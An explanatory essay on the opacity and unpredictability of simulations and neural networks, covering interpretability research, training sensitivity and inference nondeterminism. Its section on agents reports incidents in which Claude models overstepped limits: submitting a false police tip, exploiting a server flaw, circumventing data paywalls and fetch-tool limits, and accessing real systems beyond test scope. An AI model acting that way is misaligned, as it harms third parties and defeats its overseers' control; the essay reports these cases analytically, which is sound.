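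Doboszewski and Elder call these simulations opaque because scientists cannot tell which features account for their successes and failures. Failing a test does not by itself make a model opaque. A model may fail because it leaves out some physics or because the computer calculates one of the tested quantities badly. The scientists may also have measured one of the 11 facts used in the tests wrongly, or misapplied it. Doboszewski and Elder take this sense of opacity from Eric Winsberg's work on climate models, and it does not depend only on the number of steps in the computation.

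Two of these possible explanations, however, lie outside the simulation. Even a perfectly transparent simulation would not by itself reveal a wrong measurement. Part of the difficulty is therefore the general one of testing many assumptions together, which scientists also face without computers. The rest seems to be opacity, because the scientists chose the models' assumptions but cannot trace how each one affects the output. For M87*, the same kind of simulation gives a clear class of models that match the observations, so the severity of the problem depends on both the program and what it simulates.

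The telescope's official images had not used machine learning when Doboszewski and Elder wrote, but researchers had developed methods that might help with a backlog of data. An image of M87* from observations made in 2018, for instance, appeared only in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder compare three methods:

- R2D2, developed for a different radio telescope array, uses a series of neural networks that each refine the previous image. Users can inspect the intermediate images, but each network remains a black box.
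- α-DPI uses a neural network to estimate features such as the diameter of the bright crescent around a black hole, then checks the estimates against the telescope data.
- PRIMO, in its current form, has no neural network. It learns recurring patterns from 30,720 simulated snapshots of gas around black holes and uses them to fill gaps in the data.

Doboszewski and Elder worry most about PRIMO, even though its algorithm is the least opaque of the three, because it learns from the gas simulations and may reproduce their faults. This matters more for Sagittarius A* than for M87*. In tests related to M87*, researchers also reconstructed black-hole images after training the algorithm on patterns that did not come from gas simulations, though it then needed more of them.

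Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can rely on opaque machine learning for familiar kinds of observation if the training data are varied enough, researchers keep track of possible biases, and the method passes tests against established results. For new kinds of observation, such as images at higher resolution, its results should also agree with those of independent methods. If these conditions hold, they see little reason to require the method to be explainable. They find the opacity of the gas simulations more troubling, because scientists do not know what to change, or even whether the change should be to the models.

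This comparison partly reflects what scientists can check each method against. R2D2 and α-DPI do work that other methods can also do, so scientists can compare the results. For the gas around Sagittarius A*, no simulation yet matches all the observations, and there is no established model to use as a standard.

### Contingent and fundamental opacity

All the obstacles so far depend to some extent on human limits. Boge and Grünke ask whether particle physics also contains opacity that no possible agent could overcome. They call such opacity fundamental, and they call opacity contingent if it depends on an agent's abilities or circumstances.

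They state the difference in logical notation. Let U(X, i, t) mean that a piece of information i about a process is relevant to an agent X at time t, but X does not know it then. Leaving out a clause about the agent's nature, their definitions amount to:

- essentially opaque to X: ∀t ∃i U(X, i, t)
- fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀t ∃i U(X, i, t)

The first line means that at every time there is something relevant that X does not know. The second extends this to every agent, whatever its nature. Essential opacity is contingent in their sense because an agent with a different nature might not face it.

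The first definition is flawed because it requires only that X never knows everything relevant, whereas Humphreys required that X be unable to know it. Under the first definition, bookbinding would be essentially opaque to a reader who could have taken a course in it but never did.

Boge and Grünke test for fundamental opacity using a being imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, with an intellect like ours but vastly more powerful. This being could read all of a simulation's code and work through every step, so the simulation would not be fundamentally opaque. The same is true of a neural network, since training and using one also means following an algorithm. A better candidate for fundamental opacity comes from Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory in which particles have exact velocities that no experiment could ever reveal.

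Simulations and neural networks are both contingently opaque, but Boge and Grünke trace the opacity to different causes. In simulations it comes mainly from complexity, and scientists adjust the program themselves as they develop it. Training adds a further cause in neural networks, because no scientist guides the individual changes to the weights and the finished network contains no record of them.

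## Why a trained network's weights do not show what it has learned

Suppose a company publishes every weight of a network that sorts photographs of skin into melanomas and harmless moles, along with the training program and all the training photographs. Anyone with a computer could then calculate the network's exact answer for a new photograph, but they would still not know which features of the photograph led to that answer.

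### Numbers that nobody chose

Nobody gave a meaning to any weight in the skin classifier. In the coffee program, by contrast, k stands for how readily the cup loses heat because the programmer decided that it should. Even the tuned cloud parameters in a climate model have a place in a formula that somebody wrote to describe clouds.

A single weight often has no meaning on its own. Suppose two units are connected in a row. The first multiplies its input by a weight a and passes on the product if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The second multiplies what it receives by a weight b. The pair multiplies every positive input by six whether a is 2 and b is 3 or a is 6 and b is 1, so someone who knows only that a is 2 knows almost nothing about what the pair computes. A weight's position is no more informative, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections,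 would leave every answer the same.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) sets out Humphreys's view of neural networks, which extends his work on simulations. Humphreys calls a network's internal representations implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people must infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are distributed because many units together represent each feature, and each unit helps represent many features. Representations in scientific models are mostly local, with one variable for temperature and another for humidity, for example. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) described opaque representations as having "features that do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and asked whether some of them might be permanently unknowable.

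In an example from Ratti, a psychiatrist can help engineers choose which quantities to extract from brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, and can later explain why each was chosen. Many networks now extract their own quantities by sliding a small grid of weights across the image and taking a weighted sum at each position. Training sets the weights in the grid, and the resulting quantities may not correspond to anything psychiatrists have studied.

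### Three features in two units

A small example shows how one unit can serve several features. Suppose a layer has only two units, but the network can lower its loss by keeping track of three things in a photograph, namely a dark patch, a ragged edge and a hair. The values of the two units form a point in a plane, so each feature can have its own direction in that plane. Two features could sit at right angles, one for each unit. Three features are furthest apart at 120 degrees:

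- dark patch: (1, 0)
- ragged edge: (−0.5, 0.87)
- hair: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit reads a feature by multiplying the two values by the two numbers for that feature and adding the products. A photograph with only a dark patch sets the units to (1, 0). The reading for the dark patch is correctly 1, but the readings for the ragged edge and the hair are both −0.5 instead of 0. The overlap between any two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5, so the reading for one feature is always affected by the others.

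If the later unit sets negative readings to zero, the errors disappear when only one feature is present. When a dark patch and a ragged edge occur together, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features occur, their directions cancel out and the units hold (0, 0), just as for a photograph with none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only for features that rarely appear together.

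The first unit is at −0.5 for both a ragged edge and a hair, so someone who inspects it alone cannot tell which is there. Researchers use the term superposition when a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer with thousands of units has room for far more directions than units if the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, and the overlaps can then be much smaller than in the plane.

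Units in real networks, usually called neurons, often respond to several kinds of input. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting such neurons into simpler parts, examines three in a small version of Google's language model Gemma 3. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method split each into 19 to 24 parts, and the parts that the researchers examined responded to narrower patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology. Researchers now dispute whether superposition is the right explanation for neurons like these.

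### What is missing from the skin classifier

Philosophers have given different accounts of what a person with all of a network's weights still lacks. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowledge of an algorithm, of the code that carries it out, and of a particular run, including the hardware and data involved.

The skin classifier's code is easy to understand. It consists of instructions to multiply, add and pass on the results, and it could be identical if engineers had trained the network to recognise birds. Engineers can also record the value of every unit during a run on one photograph, and may find that the software cropped out the mole or that a new processor rounded some numbers differently. They know the rule by which training changed the weights, but they do not know the network's algorithm, which is the rule, if there is a concise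 one, by which the finished network tells a melanoma from a mole. A hospital would not learn that rule by asking the manufacturer for its source code.

Florian Boge's *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022) distinguishes opacity about how a network learned from opacity about what it learned. Suppose most melanomas in the training photographs lie next to a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The network may then classify almost any mole beside a ruler as a melanoma. Ratti notes that scientists find such errors, known as shortcuts, hard to anticipate because people often cannot put what the network relies on into meaningful concepts.

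People can recognise a ruler, so an engineer who notices that the network relies on rulers knows part of what it learned. She can also broadly explain how it learned this, since relying on rulers lowered the loss. Boge worries about cases where the network might instead rely on a faint texture that indicates cancer but that no dermatologist has described. Researchers would then have made a discovery, in a sense, without having the concepts to explain it.

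Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that models fail to give people understanding mainly because evidence linking the model to the phenomenon is lacking, rather than because the model is complex. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies moles by appearance can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its weights. Sullivan is much less hopeful about a network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, because the evidence for a link is so weak, and making the network smaller and easier to read would not supply that evidence.

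Sullivan is right that simplicity is not enough, because "a ruler means melanoma" is a transparent rule that teaches nobody anything about melanoma. But the dermatologists' evidence is about skin, so it supports the classifier only if the classifier responds to skin. To establish that, someone has to find out what the network learned, or at least test it on photographs without rulers. The strength of the link therefore depends partly on the opacity that Sullivan treats as secondary.

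Ratti agrees with Sullivan that opacity does not obstruct every scientific aim. Biologists who study cancer genes usually want a mechanism, an account of which parts of a cell act on which others. They cannot extract one from a large network, because they cannot match its components to those of a cell. They can still use the network to sort tumours into types and compare the types with clinical and laboratory measurements. But Ratti is concerned that, if networks are good at classifying and bad at explaining, scientists who rely on them may come to put classification first, even in a field that used to aim at mechanisms.

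### Why training is hard to follow

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) examine Boge's "how" in more detail. They use "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how its weights change during training. Learning opacity affects even the engineers who run the training. For example, some networks memorise their training examples and then, long afterwards, abruptly begin to answer new ones correctly. This effect, called grokking, surprised researchers.

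Stein and Raidl compare training with complex natural systems such as the weather. The weights at any moment are the state of the system, the update rule moves it from one state to the next, and the training data are its environment. They argue that training shares three properties with natural systems and that each makes training harder to understand.

The logistic map, a simple formula from population biology, shows how sensitive a result can be to its starting point. Each new value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the previous value. After ten rounds, the formula gives 0.530 if it starts from 0.51 and 0.996 if it starts from 0.52.

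For networks, Stein and Raidl rely mainly on older experiments about how engineers draw the random starting weights. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio trained networks whose units used the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any input to a value between −1 and 1. The curve is steep near zero and almost flat further out. At an input of 3 its slope is about a hundredth of its slope at 0, so the update rule barely changes the weights that feed into such a unit. If many units start out on the flat parts, training may be very slow or fail. Glorot and Bengio found that switching between two ways of drawing the starting weights could change the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues reported a network that learned its task with one way of drawing the starting weights and failed to learn with another.

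These experiments compared ways of drawing all the starting weights, so they do not show that slightly changing one starting weight would have had such an effect. Stein and Raidl call the change small because only the parameters of the random distribution differed. This understates the change, since altering those parameters changes every starting weight. They also compare the 12 points with the 13.7-point improvement in winning entries to a well-known image-recognition contest between 2012 and 2017. The tasks were different, so the comparison is little help in judging the size of the effect.

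Training involves feedback, because each weight affects the slope of the loss, and the slope determines how every weight changes next. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, a and b, and its output is a × b × input. For a training example with input 1 and correct output 6, the slope of the squared error with respect to a is 2 × (a × b − 6) × b. If a is 1 and b is 2, the slope is −16 and the update rule raises a. If a is 1 and b is 7, the slope is 14 and the rule lowers a. The change in a therefore depends on b, which is changing at the same time in a way that depends on a.

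Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be why researchers have struggled to find a workable theory of how individual weights move in realistic networks. Researchers run experiments instead, but Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 paper by Moritz Herrmann and colleagues, who found that machine learning experiments are often biased towards the result researchers hope for, and that the assumptions behind statistical tests rarely hold. Researchers have been unable to reproduce some published findings about how networks behave.

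What a network learns depends on its training examples and on the order in which it sees them. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, beginning with easy cases such as squares and circles. How well it did on new shapes depended on when they switched to the harder ones. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. After training on the altered image, the system changed its answers to 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have expected from looking at the data.

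### Whether some of this opacity is permanent

Stein and Raidl argue that engineers cannot remove these three properties without changing how networks learn, so some of the opacity "may be irreducible". They add that learning opacity is not due to cognitive limitation, and that trying to reduce opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless engineers build systems to be interpretable from the start.

Their own example from population biology counts against the argument. The logistic map with the factor 4 is extremely sensitive to its starting value, yet mathematicians understand it completely. If we write x as the square of the sine of an angle, each round simply doubles the angle:

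xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

where θ is the angle that belongs to the starting value. After ten rounds, any small difference in the starting angle has grown 1,024 times. So a system can be sensitive without being hard to understand. In nature, sensitivity also hampers prediction because scientists can never measure the starting state exactly. Stein and Raidl recognise that this problem does not arise in training, where the computer stores the starting weights and follows a known rule. They locate the difficulty in what they call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general character of the result without doing the calculation.

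A researcher with more experience or a better theory can foresee more, so learning opacity seems to have something to do with cognitive limits. The history of starting weights suggests the same. Glorot and Bengio worked out why their networks were learning badly and proposed a better way of drawing the weights, based on the number of connections each layer has. Kaiming He and colleagues then adapted the idea to another kind of unit. Stein and Raidl are right that choosing starting weights still involves guesswork, but these researchers reduced it by understanding part of the process, without having to remove networks' sensitivity to their starting weights.

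A finished network also need not be opaque just because the path its weights took during training was. In the example with a and b, training may end near 2 and 3, or near 1.5 and 4, depending on the starting weights. Either way, the network has learned to multiply by six. In larger networks, though, different starting weights can also lead to different answers on new examples. Even then, the finished weights are fixed, and researchers can experiment on them for as long as they like.

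A more modest version of the conclusion seems right. Running the training may be the only way to find out the exact path of billions of weights. Stein and Raidl themselves think a coarser description of the network might be promising, much as scientists describe a gas without following each molecule. They also leave open whether explanations of training that work for one set of data hold for others, since they know of no study that has tested this.

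### The dispute over readable neurons

Because some neurons have several unrelated functions, many researchers had concluded that they could not study a network through its neurons at all. They instead trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity using a much larger set of features, and studied those features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that this step had been largely unnecessary.

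Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects. He and others found a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of unrelated features packed together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape shared by cats and cars. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that when Cammarata added later improvements in network design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

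He explains most of the remaining puzzles by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The things it responds to look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron.

Cammarata also examined Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier results were far worse. In 2023, an Anthropic study of a small language model gave the median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

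IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of networks at Google DeepMind, publicly objected that Cammarata's claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. The figures do depend heavily on how one uses such words. One of Cammarata's neurons, which responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, could be counted as doing one job or three. Cammarata acknowledges that such choices change the percentages, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

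*Media Monitor* reports stronger criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of leading models at less than 0.01%. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person could label nine out of ten components of a machine and still understand almost nothing about how they work together.

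In November, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire published measurements from another Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs to zero and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but random text is an easy comparison, and a description could pass this test while missing finer distinctions. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron with predictions based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

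*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous researcher, extends the first measurement to 23 models. It measures how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Someone trying to explain one word of its output would therefore have more neurons to consider, even if every neuron were readable.

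Work outside Goodfire also supports the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations in terms of neurons need no more components than explanations in terms of the features from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, where earlier work had mostly looked at what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards the word "John" for inputs as different as the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

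Superposition may still occur in a language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it there because that is where the need to compress information is greatest. If so, the overlapping directions in the plane illustrate the residual stream fairly well, even though they are a poor picture of most neurons.

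This evidence favours Cammarata's view that most neurons have a role people can describe, and it weakens the suspicion that networks work mainly with concepts foreign to us. The weights themselves are still just as hard to read. Researchers found these roles by running models on large amounts of text and switching neurons off, and could not have found them by reading the weights. A neuron's role also doesn't reveal everything the model has learned. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them one by one, but would still have to work out how they combine to produce the answer.

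## Why a machine's behaviour cannot always be predicted

A researcher who could explain every neuron in a language model might still be unable to predict what the model will write next. Unpredictability often accompanies opacity, but neither requires the other.

An opaque machine can still be predictable. The users of a sealed box that prints the time of the next high tide at a harbour may not know whether it contains gears, a printed table or a neural network. But on many coasts high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, so someone who has read a few weeks of printouts can forecast the next one fairly well. The logistic map, a one-line formula from population biology, is transparent enough for anyone who can multiply to follow, but forecasts of its later values soon fail unless the forecaster knows the starting value very precisely.

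| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The program for cooling coffee | The logistic map, if someone has to measure its starting value |
| Opaque | The sealed tide calculator | An AI agent on a website that its developers have never seen |

A machine's place in this table depends on who is predicting and what they want to know. Turing could have worked out the next reply of his small program, but he doubted that its users could. A forecaster may be confident that a weather model will produce a warm July but not know whether it will produce rain on 9 July. Someone with an exact copy of a machine can often predict the machine's behaviour by running the copy first, but only if they already have the input the machine will receive.

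### Small differences that grow

Scientists call the kind of sensitivity that the logistic map shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Stein and Raidl give the further example of a ball on the peak of a gable roof, where a tiny displacement decides which side it rolls down. Edward Lorenz made the first thorough study of such a system in 1963, while working on convection in the atmosphere. The biologist Robert May popularised the logistic map in 1976. Its general form has a variable r in place of the 4:

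xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the size of a population in generation n, as a fraction of the largest possible size, and r is its growth rate. With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.51, the first result is 4 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.9996. The table compares this run with one that starts from 0.52.

| Generation | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
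| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 | 0.561 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 | 0.465 |

More accurate measurements do not always improve a forecast. Suppose a population starts at 0.51, so that its tenth generation is 0.530. A biologist who measures the start as 0.513 will forecast 0.462, which is fairly close, but a colleague who measures it more accurately, as 0.512, will forecast 0.075. Scientists often test a model by checking whether better measurements improve its forecasts. Stein and Raidl explain that a model of a sensitive system can fail this test even when it is exactly right.

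With r = 4, a small error roughly doubles in each generation on average. Each extra decimal place in the starting value therefore extends the forecast by only about three generations. Forecasting the hundredth generation would take more than 30 decimal places, which is more precise than any count of animals. Small measurement errors limit simulations of the real atmosphere in the same way.

### Processes without a shortcut

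Someone who knows the starting value exactly can use the angle formula to calculate the tenth generation of the logistic map without calculating the earlier ones. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many processes have no such shortcut. He called a process computationally irreducible if its result cannot be found with much less work than carrying out every step.

Two of the rules he studied illustrate the difference. Each applies to a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. This rule has a shortcut. A cell will be 1 after 1,024 rounds if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start.

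Under Rule 30, a cell whose left-hand neighbour is 0 becomes 1 if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour is 1. If the left-hand neighbour is 1, the cell becomes 1 only if both it and its right-hand neighbour are 0. If the row starts with a single 1, that cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectured that Rule 30 is irreducible, and that most processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are too.

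Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The Game of Life can imitate any computer program, so no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Both results concern what happens over unlimited time. Anyone can find out what a program does in a fixed number of steps by running it, so the question there is whether a faster way exists. A theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 implies that no single method can forecast what every program will have done after a given number of steps while taking far fewer steps itself.

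A method that fails for some programs may still work for others, so these theorems do not prove that Rule 30, or any particular climate model or language model, lacks a shortcut. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the middle cell of Rule 30 after n rounds always takes at least about n steps. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, or a million for 1,000 rounds, so a much faster method might exist even if the answer is yes.

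Irreducibility also applies only to the exact result. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that people can sometimes predict the large-scale behaviour of an irreducible rule by grouping its cells into blocks and ignoring the fine detail. One of their examples was a rule that can simulate any computer program. Someone who only needs to know roughly what a machine will do may therefore find a shortcut, even if there is no shortcut to the exact result.

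### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions only approximately. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer rounds it, usually to about 16 significant digits. It rounds again after each addition, which means that the order of the additions can affect the last digit:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

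In a sensitive calculation, a small rounding error grows. An error in the sixteenth decimal place that doubles at every step reaches about 0.1 after 50 steps. Two programs that compute the logistic map from the same starting value but arrange the formula differently may therefore soon give unrelated results.

Rounding can also change what a language model writes. At each step, the network scores every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the one with the highest score. Even then, most services do not produce the same text every time from the same prompt.

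Suppose that one token's score is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and another's is 0.6. If the computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, rounding makes the first token's score slightly higher. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, the tokens tie, and the program may pick the second. Such discrepancies are more likely in real models because they usually store numbers with far fewer digits.

In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why the order of addition changes from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the change to the varying load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in any order. This can happen, but the study found that it is not the main cause. Load matters because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *Towards Deterministic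 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and so the order of addition. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

*The Unseen Variable* reports that researchers asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a harmless difference in wording can change the rest of the text.

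When the researchers replaced the software with a version that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Engineers can therefore remove this source of variation without understanding the network any better. Being able to repeat an answer helps anyone who wants to investigate it afterwards, but people still cannot predict what the model will write without running it.

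### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained system can always give the same output for the same input and still surprise people when it receives an unfamiliar one. Suppose a network is trained on three examples, in which the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The functions x and x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit these examples perfectly, but for an input of 5, the first gives 5 and the second gives 65. Neither the training data nor a test on the same three inputs can show which of the two the network has learned.

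In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen further trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences of the familiar kind. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. On these, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66%, and nobody could have identified the worst ones from their scores on the ordinary test.

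Simulations can also be unreliable outside the range of their data. Modellers tune the cloud formulas of a climate model to the observed climate, then run the model for a warmer one. But scientists have reason to trust part of the model there, because energy is still conserved in a warmer climate and the equations for moving air still hold. Most neural networks have no such laws built in.

### Agents on real websites

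An AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as a web browser, constantly meets inputs that nobody chose in advance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action that the company had not intended its Claude models to take:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
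- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

The best-documented case took place on July 18, in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a message about seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description of the killer. The police later found the message in their records, marked as spam.

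Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The developers could hardly have foreseen this particular tip, because they did not know which page the model would land on. They could more easily have foreseen that a model instructed to try out tasks on random pages would eventually fill in a form that mattered to someone.

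The other cases have more of a pattern. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's view that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Someone who knows this can predict that a blocked agent might look for a workaround, but not which one it will find.

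The report gives no basis for predicting how often this will happen. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts the company reviewed and the share of runs affected. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This precaution works even if no one can predict what an agent will try, because an agent without a connection cannot send a form to the police.

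### Why averages are easier to predict

The logistic map is erratic from one generation to the next, but its long-run behaviour is regular. With r = 4, almost every starting value leads to an average of 0.5 over many generations, and about 20% of the values fall below 0.1. Climate scientists depend on a similar regularity when they project average temperatures for decades in which nobody can forecast the weather on a given day. Weather forecasters also use it when they run a model many times from slightly different starting states. If it rains in 70% of the runs, they can report a 70% chance of rain.

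The same reasoning applies to a machine that behaves in a certain way with probability p on each run. If the runs are independent, the share of n runs that show the behaviour typically differs from p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a machine shows a behaviour with probability 0.2, the standard error of the observed frequency is 4 percentage points over 100 runs and 0.4 over 10,000. Knowing the probability hardly helps to predict whether a single run will show the behaviour.

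Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly lie between about 11% and 35%. Even so, anyone planning another 1,000 runs under the same conditions should expect a hundred or more such cases.

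A failure rate depends on the conditions under which it is measured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company first found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only those three and a fourth it already knew about, or about one in 120 million. Neither figure is a general rate for Claude, because all four incidents happened in tests from a single outside partner, whose set-up had connected the models to the internet by mistake. The risk in those tests was presumably far higher than either average.

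Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something harmful once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding nothing, but 100 million requests from the public will produce about 100 cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful output, even if it never does so during the test. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so they can extrapolate to far more prompts than they tested. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so it is little help when people use the model in a new way.

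Researchers also forecast the abilities of models that do not exist yet. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research group METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then calculated the task length, in human time, at which a model's success rate fell to 50%. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024. The trend supports a rough forecast for next year's models, but a model that reaches one hour by this measure still fails at about half of the tasks of that length, and researchers cannot predict from the trend which ones it will fail.

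Forecasts for a particular skill are less dependable. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data on how performance at specific tasks changes as models improve at predicting text. Only 39% of cases closely followed the simple trend forecasters had hoped for, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

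## Tracing a decision back to its causes

People who could not predict a decision may still want to trace it afterwards, and "trace" can mean four different things. Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. A record shows what happened, such as when the application arrived, which version of the program handled it and what the program returned. An exact replay runs the same version on the same application and gets the same refusal. A causal account identifies what in the computation caused the refusal, and so what would have changed it. A reason is a claim, such as "your debts are too high for your income", that the applicant can check for accuracy or dispute as irrelevant.

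A complete record of a neural network's run may explain nothing to her, and a causal account may refer to units inside the network that mean just as little. A program can also print a sensible reason that had no influence on the refusal. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces after the fact. It is faithful only if it reports what in fact produced the output. (Whether the law entitles her to an explanation is a separate question.)

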